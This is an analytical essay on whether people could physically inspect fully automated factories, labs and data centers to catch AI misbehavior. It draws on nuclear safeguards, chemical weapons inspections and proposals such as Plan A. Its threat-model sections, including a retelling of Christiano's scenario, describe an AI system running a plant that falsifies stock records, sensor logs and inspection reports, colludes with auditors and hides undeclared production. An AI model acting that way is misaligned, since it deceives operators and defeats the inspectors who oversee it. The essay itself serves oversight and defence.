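# Inspecting fully automated factories, laboratories and data centers as a safeguard against AI misbehavior

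## What fully automated facilities are and why people would inspect them

A lights-out facility is a factory, laboratory or data center that runs for long periods with no people on its floor. Engineers also use the term "dark factory", because machines guided by sensors can work with the lights off. VnExpress' *No lights, no workers* loosely defines such facilities as having little or no human presence, but also gives a stricter definition from the German engineering company Siemens, which includes only sites that need no staff on the premises.

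For decades, governments have sent people into industrial sites to check the owners' claims about them, most systematically under nuclear safeguards and arms control treaties. An inspector here is a person independent of the operator (the company, state or AI system that runs the facility). The inspector compares the facility with the operator's declaration, a formal statement of what the facility is, contains and produces. Physical inspectability is the degree to which outsiders can enter a facility, observe and measure it, and so establish what it makes and does.

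Automation removes the people who used to see what was going on, and it lets designers leave out the lighting, walkways and breathable air that a visitor would need. It also puts software, increasingly AI, in charge of the machines. Could people still catch an AI system, or someone using one, building something undeclared?

### How empty the plants are

The standard example is a plant near Mount Fuji where FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robots and machine-tool controllers, uses robots to build robots. According to VnExpress, by 2003 the plant ran unsupervised for up to a month at a time and made around 50 robots a day. *The last one turns off the lights* (2025), an article from the German industrial trade fair Hannover Messe, cites the operators for the same figure of 30 days. It adds that people usually come in only to inspect the equipment regularly.

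Other accounts describe more people in the building. Tilley, in *Automation, robotics, and the factory of the future*, reports that four people per shift supervise the robots at a FANUC plant in Oshino. FANUC's *Introduction of Factories* claims only that the machining halls can run unmanned "for long hours, including nights and weekends", and says that workers on the same sites assemble spindles and heavy parts alongside collaborative robots. These accounts may describe different buildings in different years. Unmanned running over nights and weekends seems the safer estimate of ordinary practice, with a month as the extreme. According to FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS*, the company's first attempt at full automation, a sheet metal hall that cuts, bends, welds and paints cabinets for robot controllers, started work in 2000, so FANUC has had time to go further if that were easy.

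Philips, the Dutch electronics company, makes electric shavers in Drachten. In *Skilled Work, Without the Worker*, Markoff (2012) described 128 robot arms there, working three shifts a day all year round inside glass cages that protect the people supervising them. The whole factory had several dozen workers per shift, about a tenth as many as its sister plant in China. Tilley's figure of nine production workers presumably covers the robot line alone, and Hannover Messe mentions a small quality team for the final checks. The site has continued to hire people. In October 2025 the staffing agency Randstad (2025) advertised for process operators for Drachten in a five-shift system, the usual Dutch way of covering every hour of the week, though the advertisement does not name the line. Philips' *Manufacturing Engineer* (2026) is a job posting for an assembly engineer to work on the site's "highly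 automated" processes.

People still work at Xiaomi's highly automated phone factory in Changping, a district of Beijing. The company's chief executive, Lei Jun, announced in 2024 that "100% of the key processes are automated", but SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* puts automation across the whole line at 81%, with people doing supervision and maintenance. New Atlas, which quoted Lei's statement, also described a few people in gowns and caps in the factory's "war room". Duc (2026), in *Inside Xiaomi’s near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds*, adds that workers load components into the machines that place them on circuit boards, and move assembled phones to the packaging equipment. The eleven lines run around the clock, so presumably the loading does too. Outsiders have also been allowed in, and Tsinghua University's *Immersion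 Day at Xiaomi* (2025) records a student tour of the phone line that April.

Chinese reporting from the second half of 2026 describes a similar arrangement in heavier industry. At Shenyang Machine Tool, more than ten gantry machining centers (large machines whose cutting head hangs from a bridge over the workpiece) run through the night while rail carts bring them parts. Zou (2026), in *市场最前沿·工厂探“新”丨老牌机床制造企业的“黑灯”实践*, a dispatch for the news agency Xinhua, reports that the night-shift inspector works in a monitoring room at the side of the hall, watching machine temperatures, spindle states, workpiece positions and energy use on a screen. At an ore-processing plant of the steel group Ansteel, the staff sit two kilometers away, and Wu and Hong (2026), in *探访“黑灯工厂”*, describe patrol and cleaning robots moving among the mills. Xie (2026), in *一线调查 被AI重塑的工厂*, reports that the engine maker Yuchai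 has cut one machining line from over 100 people to a few who do maintenance and monitoring. Xinhua's *Smart manufacturing brings about AI-native factories in China* (2026) reports three lights-out factories at an air-conditioner complex of the electronics company TCL in Guangzhou, and a line at its rival Gree that went from over 70 people to 20.

Hannover Messe uses the term "lights-sparse" for facilities that people enter when maintenance, setup, audits or exceptions require it. Hardly any of these accounts gives a schedule for the visits, which would help an inspector know how long a hall normally goes unseen. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) counted a record 5 million industrial robots in the world's factories in 2025. China installed 354,000 that year, 59% of installations worldwide, according to China Daily's *Chinese factories embrace robot-driven production* (2026).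 Neither figure shows how many plants run without people on site.

### What workers noticed

Workers in a staffed factory provide some oversight of their employer, even though they weren't hired to do so. They know what parts come in, and they handle the finished product. A foreman who gets a strange order, or the usual order in a strange quantity, can question it openly and eventually tell a union, a journalist or the police. An owner who wants to make something in secret has to find people who will keep quiet, and a bigger project requires more of them.

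According to Duc, people still do two jobs at Xiaomi's Changping factory, one where components enter the line and the other where phones leave it. Those are the two places where an inspector would most want a human witness. If Xiaomi automates these jobs next, which seems the obvious step, the loss to oversight will be larger than the number of workers suggests.

Workers used to learn much of what they knew through their senses. At a hot-rolling mill in Liuzhou that Xie visited, they judged the temperature of a steel plate by its color and the state of a machine by how it shook. Now one of them confirms the critical steps from a control room, and a team leader there thinks the new instruments catch fine scratches better than the eye did. That is a gain for quality control, but the value for oversight depends on what the instruments are set up to detect. None of the equipment described here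 is meant to check what a line is making or for whom. A four-legged robot patrols Yuchai's shop day and night for hazards, which Xie's report lists as missing protective gear, blocked fire hydrants, leaks and power failures. Shenyang's cameras, according to Wu and Hong, raise the alarm at open flames and smoking. At Yuchai's remaining manual stations, industrial cameras also track workers' movements to prevent assembly errors.

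Human workers are a limited check on what a factory does. A worker who drills the same bracket all year may not know what product it goes into, and plenty of workers have kept their employers' secrets. Sensors also record far more than people remember. The Shenyang plant collects data on every step from order to delivery and mirrors it in a "digital twin", a software model that runs in step with the real line. An inspector who could trust that record would learn more from it than from questioning workers.

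The hard part is trusting the automated system, and the people who remain are not well placed to help. The night-shift inspector in Shenyang sits beside the hall and could presumably walk in and look, but the operators at the Ansteel plant are two kilometers away and would be misled if the screen were wrong.

### How a factory could come to hide something

The threat develops in steps. First, an AI system takes over deciding which orders to run, on which machines and with which parts. People then stop following how the work gets done, because there is too much of it or they no longer understand it, and judge the system by results such as units shipped, tests passed and money earned. Later, the same system, or copies of it, starts writing the stock records, inspection reports and sensor logs. At that point it can divert a pallet of motors and falsify the stock count to hide the loss.

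Companies have put parts of this in place for ordinary reasons. Duc describes how Xiaomi's manufacturing platform recalculates pump pressure when the weather thickens the glue, and the same platform tracks component inventories and completed batches. At TCL's complex, more than 2,000 AI agents run in parallel, and according to the Xinhua report on TCL and Gree, they help most with product inspection. Nothing suggests that the software at either plant has deceived anybody. But the plants combine control, testing and bookkeeping because doing so is efficient, and a company would need a reason to separate them again.

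In a 2021 story, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined how people could lose the ability to check what automated factories do. Machine learning systems begin by running factories, warehouses and construction, and everyone can see that it works. Then the factory designs become too complicated for people to evaluate, so people judge them by their results. In one of the scandals that follow, the narrator's own factory colludes with the auditors who assess the value of its output and delivers an excellent quarterly report with no revenue behind it. People respond sensibly by auditing the auditors, adding cameras, and penalizing systems whose figures later turn out to be false. But machines build the new sensors and other machines interpret the data. By the end, nobody can tell whether a factory makes widgets or weapons without asking another AI system, which training has shaped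 to ensure that nothing ever appears wrong. When the collapse comes, machines corrupt or destroy the sensors, and the reports still show no problems.

The people in this story visit a factory, take it apart, and find robots and components whose purpose they cannot work out. A right of entry would not have saved them, because they had lost every measurement that did not pass through an AI system and most of the understanding they would have needed to use such measurements.

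Christiano offered the story as a scenario rather than a forecast. In it, alignment is somewhat harder and the outcome worse than he expects, but society handles AI more competently than he expects. He guessed that the story lies around the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these. Its AI systems do what training rewarded, which was to make things look good, and have no secret ambitions. He noted that one could rewrite the story with systems that behave well only until they have the power to do otherwise, and he expected those versions to go wrong somewhat earlier.

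As of early December 2026, there is no public record of an AI system covertly manufacturing anything. It is unclear how reassuring this is, because few plants have given an AI system enough control to try, and a successfully concealed attempt would not be on record. Still, anyone asked to pay for inspections should know that the case for inspecting these facilities for AI misbehavior rests on argument so far.

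### How soon people could drop out altogether

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough discussion note from the research organization Forethought, argues that people may not stay in every factory for another fifty years. If they did, much of the work on inspecting automated facilities could wait. The note outlines a scenario in which physical production speeds up in three stages.

In the first stage, AI systems direct human workers, who wear cameras and microphones and get advice in real time. Better workers, better-run firms and more people moving into manual jobs might raise physical output about tenfold. In the second stage, fully autonomous robot factories build the robots and machines for more robot factories. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines do the building and might double in number in days or weeks.

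Forethought estimates that the robot factories would initially double in roughly a year, and it uses two methods to get this figure. The first compares what factories produce in a year with the value of their capital. For US manufacturing the ratio is about a half, which gives a doubling time of two years, and Forethought shortens this by assuming that very capable AI would run the plants better. The second is based on how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost. A robot that costs about $100,000 and does some $240,000 worth of work a year needs five months. The need to build new factories raises that estimate, and cheap AI labor then partly lowers it again. Forethought trusts this second method less. The explosion has not begun. Forethought says the latest doubling of the world's robots took six years, and the 9% growth that IFR reports for 2025 would, if it continued, double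 them in about eight.

These stages would look very different to an inspector. In the first, the human workers are potential witnesses, although people who follow step-by-step instructions through an earpiece may have little idea what they are making. Once robots have replaced them, there are no witnesses. If the number of robots doubled every year, it would grow 32-fold in five years, and an inspectorate would have trouble hiring at that rate. Forethought also expects robots and equipment to become less humanlike over time, because designs that don't have to suit a human body can be more efficient.

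Others think robots will need people for a very long time. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI systems, together with their mines, factories and power plants, could maintain and expand themselves without any human labor. Cotra, who works at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years.

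Lee's main reason is repair. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow grinds down is not worth having, while a human body lasts for decades and heals. He also points to Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed to work well six years earlier but are still not everywhere. He expects specialized machines to do 95 to 99% of a job and people to do the rest. Because the rest includes work in mines, on telephone poles and in crawl spaces all over the world, he thinks it will take tens of millions of people. Cotra replies that thousands of humanoid robots are already produced each year, and that they mostly lack the intelligence to use their bodies, which is the part improving fastest.

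The plants of 2026 fit Lee's description. At Changping, robots do the assembly and a person brings the parts. But Cotra and Lee are arguing about an entire economy without people, and hiding something in one building takes much less automation. FANUC's machining halls still need repairs, yet they run unattended through a weekend. A technician who comes in to change a motor may not see much of what the line has made since the last visit. Lee grants that an AI system could direct people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them at a reasonable cost, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. Cotra worries that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a small group of coerced or willing helpers will be enough. So Lee's argument gives good grounds for expecting someone to be in or near most factories for years, but weaker grounds for expecting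 that person to know what the factory makes.

### What an inspection would look for

A facility can depart from its declaration in many ways, but most of them come down to five.

1. An undeclared product. The line makes something that the declaration leaves out, perhaps for a few hours a week. Flexible equipment helps: Xiaomi can switch phone models by changing components and assembly parameters, and a machining center cuts whatever shape its program describes. Hannover Messe's remark that fully dark production currently pays only for highly standardized goods cuts the other way, since a line tuned to one product is awkward to misuse.
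2. Diverted materials or parts. Declared production carries on, and some of what came in for it ends up somewhere else.
3. A hidden function in a declared product. The right number of air conditioners leaves the plant, each one free of leaks and scratches, and each with something in its controller that no test looks for.
4. Undeclared rooms or capacity. Part of the site is missing from the declaration, or the site can make more than the operator admits. Xiaomi's marketing promised a phone every second where SlashGear arrives at one every 3.15 seconds. That exaggeration was harmless. A line that ran three times faster than its declared speed would have two thirds of its output off the books.
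5. Falsified monitoring. Cameras, seals or logs show a normal day that did not happen. This can cover for any of the other violations, so an inspector cannot settle the rest of the list with instruments that the operator's own systems are able to alter.

An inspector's work depends greatly on who is deceiving whom. If an AI system is deceiving the company that operates the plant, the company wants the inspection to succeed. It will hand over drawings, stop the line when asked, let inspectors saw products in half and pay for new sensors. But much of what the company knows about its own plant may come from that same AI system, including the drawings, the stock list and even the warning that a certain hall is unsafe to enter this week. The company could therefore give inspectors false information in good faith.

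The inspector gets none of that help when the operator uses AI to deceive outsiders. This operator controls the gate, the schedule and the tour route, and can always say, sometimes truthfully, that a closed door protects a trade secret. An operator gives up very little by letting students tour the phone production line. Before any suspicion arises, the inspector needs rights that the operator cannot withdraw.

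Real cases could fall in between. If a company judges its plant by results, likes those results, and would face a recall or prosecution over any problem found, it has a motive not to look very hard, even while its own AI system is deceiving it. If an AI system operates the facility and no person can overrule it, nobody inside wants the inspector to succeed.

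## Finding the sites and gaining the right to enter them

Inspectors can only visit a building that someone has declared or that their own side has found. In the 1980s, Iraq hid uranium enrichment work from inspectors even though it had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states are turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. About twice a year, IAEA inspectors checked the fuel at the declared reactors and stores at Tuwaitha, a research center near Baghdad, and found it in place. The enrichment work was going on in other buildings at Tuwaitha, which the inspectors had no routine right to enter, and at sites that Iraq had never declared.

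One of those sites was Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, where Iraq was installing large electromagnets to separate uranium isotopes. The method uses a lot of electricity, so a heavy power line would have been an obvious clue. David Kay, who led several inspections after the 1991 Gulf War, later described how the Iraqis powered the plant through an underground cable from a substation several kilometers away. They had also put it inside a large military zone, so it needed no conspicuous fence of its own. Exposing the program took a lost war, a defector's account and a Security Council resolution with sweeping inspection rights. Even then, when inspectors chased trucks carrying the magnets away in June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads.

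Iraq also tried to exploit the inspection timetable. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash program to make a bomb core from the safeguarded fuel between two IAEA visits. The war started before Iraq could finish.

The IAEA's main answer was the Additional Protocol, a model agreement from 1997 that some 140 states have since brought into force. A state with a protocol has to declare much more than its nuclear material, including every building on a nuclear site and the workshops that make parts for enrichment centrifuges. Inspectors can then use "complementary access" to check that the declaration is complete. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting the site and want to see another building. In exceptional cases they can give less. They can also ask to take environmental samples at a location the state never declared. If the state cannot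 let them in, it has to make every reasonable effort to satisfy them some other way, for example at a neighboring location.

These notice periods suit nuclear inspections because enriching uranium leaves particles that a cotton swipe can pick up long afterwards. A machining center used to cut undeclared parts over a weekend may leave only metal shavings like those from its declared work, and the operator can delete the program file in a second. The protocol also limits access to regular working hours unless the state agrees otherwise. That is reasonable for a plant with staff, but a lights-out plant does much of its work when nobody is there.

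### What someone outside can still see

Automation removes some of the clues to a hidden site and leaves others. A factory without people still uses electricity, almost all of which ends up as heat. Someone still has to build it, bring in materials and take the products away. But there are no commuters, the car park can be tiny, and the operator has few jobs to advertise. Anyone who read a staffing agency's advertisement for round-the-clock process operators in Drachten could tell that some plant in the town ran day and night, but a fully unmanned plant would not need to recruit such workers.

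The loss of whistleblowers probably matters most. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's nuclear site at Dimona, gave a British newspaper photographs he had taken inside. Satellite pictures could show the buildings at Dimona but not the rooms where he had worked. At a fully automated plant, the construction crew may be the last large group to see the inside, and they leave before production starts. After that, the possible witnesses are maintenance technicians, drivers, suppliers and whoever pays the electricity bill, each of whom sees a small part.

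Data centers are the easiest of these facilities to spot. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes leading systems with more than 100,000 AI chips that use as much power as a medium-sized city. The research group Epoch AI estimates the power of large AI data centers partly from satellite pictures. Its analysts count the cooling units on and around a building and work out how much heat they can remove, which gives a rough upper limit on the power the chips can use. Satellite pictures, building permits and company announcements can together show where a big site is, how fast it is growing and roughly how large it will be. They cannot show which chips are inside or what the chips are computing, and this method works best on sites that an analyst already has a reason to look at.

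Inspectors could also know a lot about the known sites without knowing how many others exist. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* identified over 500 systems from public sources and estimated that these were only 10–20% of all AI supercomputers. Presumably, nobody was trying to hide most of the missing ones. A government could find many more with customs records, utility data and its own satellites, but 10–20% is a low starting point for an industry with such large buildings.

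Factories are harder to find. An industrial robot typically draws a few kilowatts or less while working, so a hall with a hundred of them may need under a megawatt, no more than many ordinary businesses use. From above, the hall looks like a warehouse. Trucks at the gate show that goods are moving but not what the goods are, and the operator of a site that makes a declared product can plausibly explain every truck. These outside signs might reveal a new robot-building complex the size of a town, but probably not a converted warehouse that makes a few hundred drones a month.

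Paper trails can help investigators find hidden sites, even without a right of entry. In *Covert Compute*, a report from the research nonprofit C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records to trace routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China, including purchases by universities and transshipment through Southeast Asia. Kondi also examined who owns an importer of $4.6 billion worth of chips. But these chips are easier to trace than ordinary factory parts because few companies make them and many governments watch them. A hidden factory could order motors, bearings and aluminum bars from any of thousands of suppliers without attracting attention.

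### Rights of entry that already exist

After inspectors identify a site, they need permission to enter it. Existing inspection systems differ in how much warning they give the operator and what they let the operator hide.

| System | Who may enter | Notice | What the operator may keep from view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine nuclear inspection | IAEA inspectors whom the state has accepted | Usually a week; 24 hours for the most sensitive material; sometimes none | Areas beyond the agreed measurement points and records |
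| Complementary access under the Additional Protocol | The same inspectors | 24 hours, or two hours for another building on a site they are already inspecting | Commercial secrets and weapons-relevant know-how, if inspectors can still do their job |
| Special nuclear inspection | The same inspectors | No fixed period; the IAEA consults the state first | Depends on the terms they reach |
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | International inspectors, plus an observer from the accusing state if the host agrees | At least 12 hours before arrival in the country, then up to 108 hours before entry to the site | Papers, screens, equipment and some rooms, under managed access |
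| US slaughterhouse inspection | Federal inspectors, who must be present for slaughter | None | No part of the plant |

The IAEA has long had the power to ask for a special inspection at an undeclared place. In February 1993 it asked to see two sites in North Korea that it suspected of holding nuclear waste, after satellite pictures suggested that someone had tried to disguise one of them. North Korea refused to let the inspectors in, and the following month announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other countries at least learned from the request that something was wrong, and the IAEA reported the refusal to the Security Council.

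Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can demand an inspection at any place in another member state. The treaty's Executive Council can block a frivolous request within 12 hours by a three-quarters majority. The host then gets time to argue about where the perimeter runs. The longest delays add up to about five days between the host learning that inspectors are coming and having to let them into the site itself, although they can watch the exits for part of that period.

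Once inspectors are inside, the treaty's managed access rules let the host remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether banned substances are present. If there are many similar buildings, the host can ask inspectors to choose a sample at random. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that whatever it has covered is innocent. These rules would partly suit an automated factory, since a company could hide its process settings and still let inspectors look at the product. Logging off the computers would be more of a problem than in a chemical plant, where the tanks and pipes remain as evidence, because what a flexible robot line makes depends largely on its software. With the computers off, an inspector could see which machines are there but learn little about what they had been making.

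No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first quarter century. States may have feared retaliation, or embarrassment if the inspectors found nothing. The threat of inspection may also have deterred some cheating. But nobody has tested the five-day timetable against a determined host, let alone one whose factory could reconfigure itself overnight.

In the United States, federal law requires a government inspector to examine animals before slaughter and carcasses afterwards. Meat cannot be sold without the mark of inspection, so a slaughterhouse has to stop work if no inspector is there. The law gives inspectors access "at all times, by day or night", to every part of the establishment, whether or not it is running. American nuclear power plants also have resident inspectors. The plant must give them the same access as regular employees and may not announce their arrival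 unless they ask it to.

Permanent inspectors don't have to give notice, because they are already on site. They also learn how the plant normally runs, which an inspector who visits on 24 hours' notice does not. But the slaughterhouse rule works because the owner needs the inspector's stamp to sell meat. A similar rule would work on a company that sells air conditioners from a fully automated plant, but not on a factory whose operator wants the robots for its own use.

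### Who can enter an automated factory under current law

The AI laws in force in late 2026 mostly require documents. California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest AI models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. Neither law gives outsiders the right to enter a factory that such a model runs.

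European Union law comes closer to providing a right of entry. The AI Act borrows the enforcement powers of an older product safety regulation, which lets national authorities make unannounced inspections and enter premises that a business uses for its trade. The Act extends these powers to companies that use AI systems as well as those that sell them, so an official could in principle enter a factory to examine, for example, the AI that keeps a robot from crushing a technician. The official would be checking whether the AI system complied with the Act, and would consider whether the factory was also making something undeclared only if that was relevant to compliance.

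Older laws let inspectors into more sites. The US Food and Drug Administration can enter drug and food factories at reasonable times. American workplace safety inspectors can usually arrive without warning, and giving unauthorized advance notice of their visits is a crime, though an employer can insist on a warrant. But their right of entry covers places "where work is performed by an employee". An automated site that a technician visits every few weeks probably still qualifies. A site with no employees at all might not, so full automation could end these inspectors' right to enter.

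These gaps matter most when the operator itself has something to hide. A company whose own AI system is deceiving it can invite any inspectors it chooses, though it may not do so unless the law requires it.

### Proposals to inspect AI

Most proposals for inspecting AI are about data centers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggested starting with usage reports and audits of the largest data centers, then moving to inspections, with an international agency to monitor the national regulators. Countries outside the system could not import advanced chips, which would give states a reason to admit inspectors. This could work because the supply chain is narrow. Belfield counts one to three companies at many steps of AI chip production, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list. Nobody has comparable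 control over factory equipment, although the makers of robot controllers and precision gears might come closest.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues for starting with low-tech visits, in which inspectors count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. These visits could begin immediately, without waiting for new hardware, but only where a state lets the inspectors in. For states that refuse, the American think tank IFP recommends that US intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor computing power.

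The strictest proposal comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing toward systems much smarter than people. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. To enforce these limits, the coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor how their owners use them. Inspectors would have ongoing physical access to the chips until tamper-resistant devices could do some of the work.

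The draft bans anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip widely used to train AI in the mid-2020s. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, fit into two servers and use roughly as much power as a handful of electric kettles. Satellites will not find something that small, so Scher and colleagues combine many methods, including mandatory reporting, purchase records, power monitoring, intelligence work, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Several of these depend on people who know where the chips are, and an automated data center would have fewer such people.

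Scher and colleagues believe their draft agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but they say that the political will does not exist and that advances in AI could weaken the agreement. The draft aims to prevent superintelligence by controlling chips and research. It covers factories mainly as places that make chips, so a fully automated factory running on permitted AI could keep building undeclared things without breaking those limits.

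### Plan A and its robot zones

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a proposal from July 2026, does deal with factories. It is a scenario by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four others in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and delay superintelligence until 2040. The project calls its proposal Plan A and describes it as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", although it does intend the effects of the deal as predictions. Axios' *First look* (2026) introduced it as a call to slow everything down from the group whose earlier scenario, AI 2027, predicted dire outcomes.

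The deal begins with finding the chips, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed some text to the scenario, explains how the two governments would do it. Most chips are in giant data centers that are hard to hide, and the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC should lead to the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would locate 98.5% of existing chips. The two countries would then move the chips to licensed "whitesites", where each could send auditors to inspect the other's chips. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast episode about the scenario, similarly put about 99% of AI computing power in data centers large enough to declare.

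The missing 1.5% could still be a lot of chips. In the scenario, a secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has around 200 million. That is 0.25% of the world total, so the 1.5% presumably refers to the cheating country's own stock, which would then be about 33 million. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a project of this size would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. The deal can therefore tolerate some cheating, as long as it achieves its purpose within that decade.

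Smuggling gives some idea of how reliable the sales records are. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading supercomputers of early 2026. The chips vary in power, but the number is close to that of the scenario's whole secret project, and they were smuggled despite US government efforts to prevent it. Plan A would have an advantage because China, as a party to the deal, could search its own territory, but China would also be the party the United States most suspected of hiding chips. I would trust the 98.5% figure more as a target than as a forecast, at least until someone has tried the method in one country and checked the result with a physical search.

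The deal later extends to factories. As AI speeds up growth in the 2030s, the participating countries confine AI-run industry to special economic zones that they all monitor, and they cap robot production. *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040* quotes the scenario's description of such a zone, with an artificial Grand Canyon beside "a city-sized factory full of robots and empty of humans". By 2036 the zones and some new high-rise settlements take up about 1% of the world, and the rest looks much as it did before. According to the essay, the scenario doesn't really explain why people would leave the preserved 99% or who would look after it once they had gone.

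Zones make the search much simpler for inspectors, because any large robot factory outside them is a violation, whatever it makes. Inside a zone, inspectors still have to find work hidden at declared sites. Iraq hid part of its program at Tuwaitha, a declared site, a short walk from the reactors that inspectors were visiting. A factory the size of a city has room for many halls that nobody has inspected.

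The cap is also loose. It lets robot production grow fourfold each year, while Forethought's estimate for the start of an industrial explosion was a doubling. The American ceiling in 2032 is 80 million robots, sixteen times the number of industrial robots in the world in 2025. The governments would have to agree on what counts as a robot and how to divide the total. A limit per person would shrink China's lead over the United States, while one based on existing stocks would preserve it.

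### Objections to Plan A

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the scenario it criticizes describes in detail how each side would monitor the other and could destroy the other's computing power, but barely describes how they would settle a disagreement. When a Chinese company makes a worrying discovery in the scenario, the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other. The same gap would affect inspections. If inspectors came to a locked hall in an industrial zone and the host called it a trade secret, someone would have to decide whether to open it. The IAEA has a board for such questions, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has its Executive Council. As the North Korean case showed, a board cannot force a host to let inspectors in, but it can at least establish that the host has broken a rule.

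The essay also doubts that China would see a need for such an invasive deal. It puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and notes that China is ahead in industrial robots, machine tools and electricity. The factory part of the deal would be especially hard for China to accept, since it would open up the industry where China is strongest. The essay's other concern is surveillance, because governments that can read most of what passes through AI systems can read almost everything if the whole economy runs on those systems.

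One of the scenario's authors replied that even a loosely structured deal would improve on the present situation, and invited critics to propose a better procedure. On China, the author argued that whichever country is falling behind has more reason to want a deal. The author also said that Plan A would still work fairly well with much stronger privacy protection, and that surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives. This is a fair defense of Plan A against those alternatives, but it doesn't address how inspectors would get into a locked hall.

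Another criticism concerns the hidden chips. In *introduction for and reactions to plan a*, a commenter asks what would happen if a secret project found a brain-like design that needed far less computing power. The reply is that such leaps have been rare. If one did happen, finding 98.5% of the chips would offer much less protection. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that politicians will see AI the way the scenario needs them to by 2028, and asks why the US government would not simply take over the AI companies. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the scenario's writers give Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening.

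### Whether there would be enough inspectors

The IAEA gives a sense of what an international inspectorate can manage. In recent years it has had somewhat under 300 inspectors for more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, and has made around 3,000 visits a year. That is roughly one inspector for every five places and a little over two visits per place each year, although the visits are far from evenly spread. The US inspects slaughterhouses and meat plants much more intensively, with about 7,000 inspection staff for about as many plants.

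Nobody has counted the world's lights-out factories, so any estimate for them is a guess. If a tenth of the 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025 worked in such plants, with 100 robots in each, there would be 5,000 plants. They would need about 1,000 inspectors at the IAEA's ratio and about 5,000 at the slaughterhouse ratio. The countries that own the robots could afford either number, but it would take years to find and train people who understand both machine tools and the software that runs them.

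In Plan A, the United States has 80 million robots in 2032. If they worked in factories of 1,000 robots each, there would be 80,000 factories, and at the IAEA's ratio of inspectors to facilities, that country alone would need about 17,000 inspectors. If production then grew as fast as the cap allows, the inspectorate would soon need several times as many. Larger factories would mean fewer gates to watch, but each inspector would have far more floor space to cover. An agreement could instead keep growth within the inspectors' capacity by issuing permits for new robots only when there are enough inspectors to check the plants that will use them.

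## Getting people safely into a building not made for them

Inspectors with a right to enter a plant must also be able to move around it safely and get close enough to see what the machines are doing. Much of their work is simple. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), nuclear inspectors rely heavily on looking, counting, measuring with tape measures, and tipping cans of nuclear material to feel their weight. To do this work, inspectors need a floor to stand on, air to breathe and enough light to read a label.

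Most factories still have features that give people access. Policy Gradients' *The Manufacturing of the Future Won't Be Human-Shaped* lists conveyor belts at hand height, stairs and walkways sized for human bodies, and warning lights meant for people to see. It compares these factories to the first electric ones, which kept the multi-story layout of steam-powered factories until engineers redesigned the floor around the flow of production. If automated factories follow the same pattern, designers will drop the human-access features when they next build a plant from scratch.

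### What inspectors lose with each feature

Lighting is the easiest missing feature to supply. A lights-out plant saves energy permanently by running without it, according to Gray's *Shining a Light on the Lack of Fully Automated "Dark Factories"*, an article from a construction company. An inspector can bring a headlamp, but it lights one spot at a time, and close examination needs more light. US poultry rules require 200 foot-candles of shadow-free light where inspectors look at the birds, about four times the level in a typical office.

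Aisles take up room that could hold stock or machines. Ocado, a British online grocer, left them out of two storage grids at its warehouse in Andover, in southern England, where robots ran along the top and lifted goods out. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019) gives each grid's size as about 120 by 80 meters and 6 meters high. A person had nowhere to stand inside. To see what was in the middle, an inspector would have had to request it through the warehouse software, which controlled what the robots brought up.

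Working height matters for a similar reason. When machines do all the lifting, builders can save land by going upwards, as they did with a 43-meter-high pallet store in Dubai. An inspector standing on the floor could reach about the lowest 5% of it.

Removing the safety fences around robots can make a factory harder to inspect. Industrial robots usually work in fenced cells and slow down around people, so a factory with no workers can remove the fences to free floor space and run the robots at full speed. But a fence also lets someone stand a meter from a running robot. Without fences, an inspector may have to stop all the machines to look at one.

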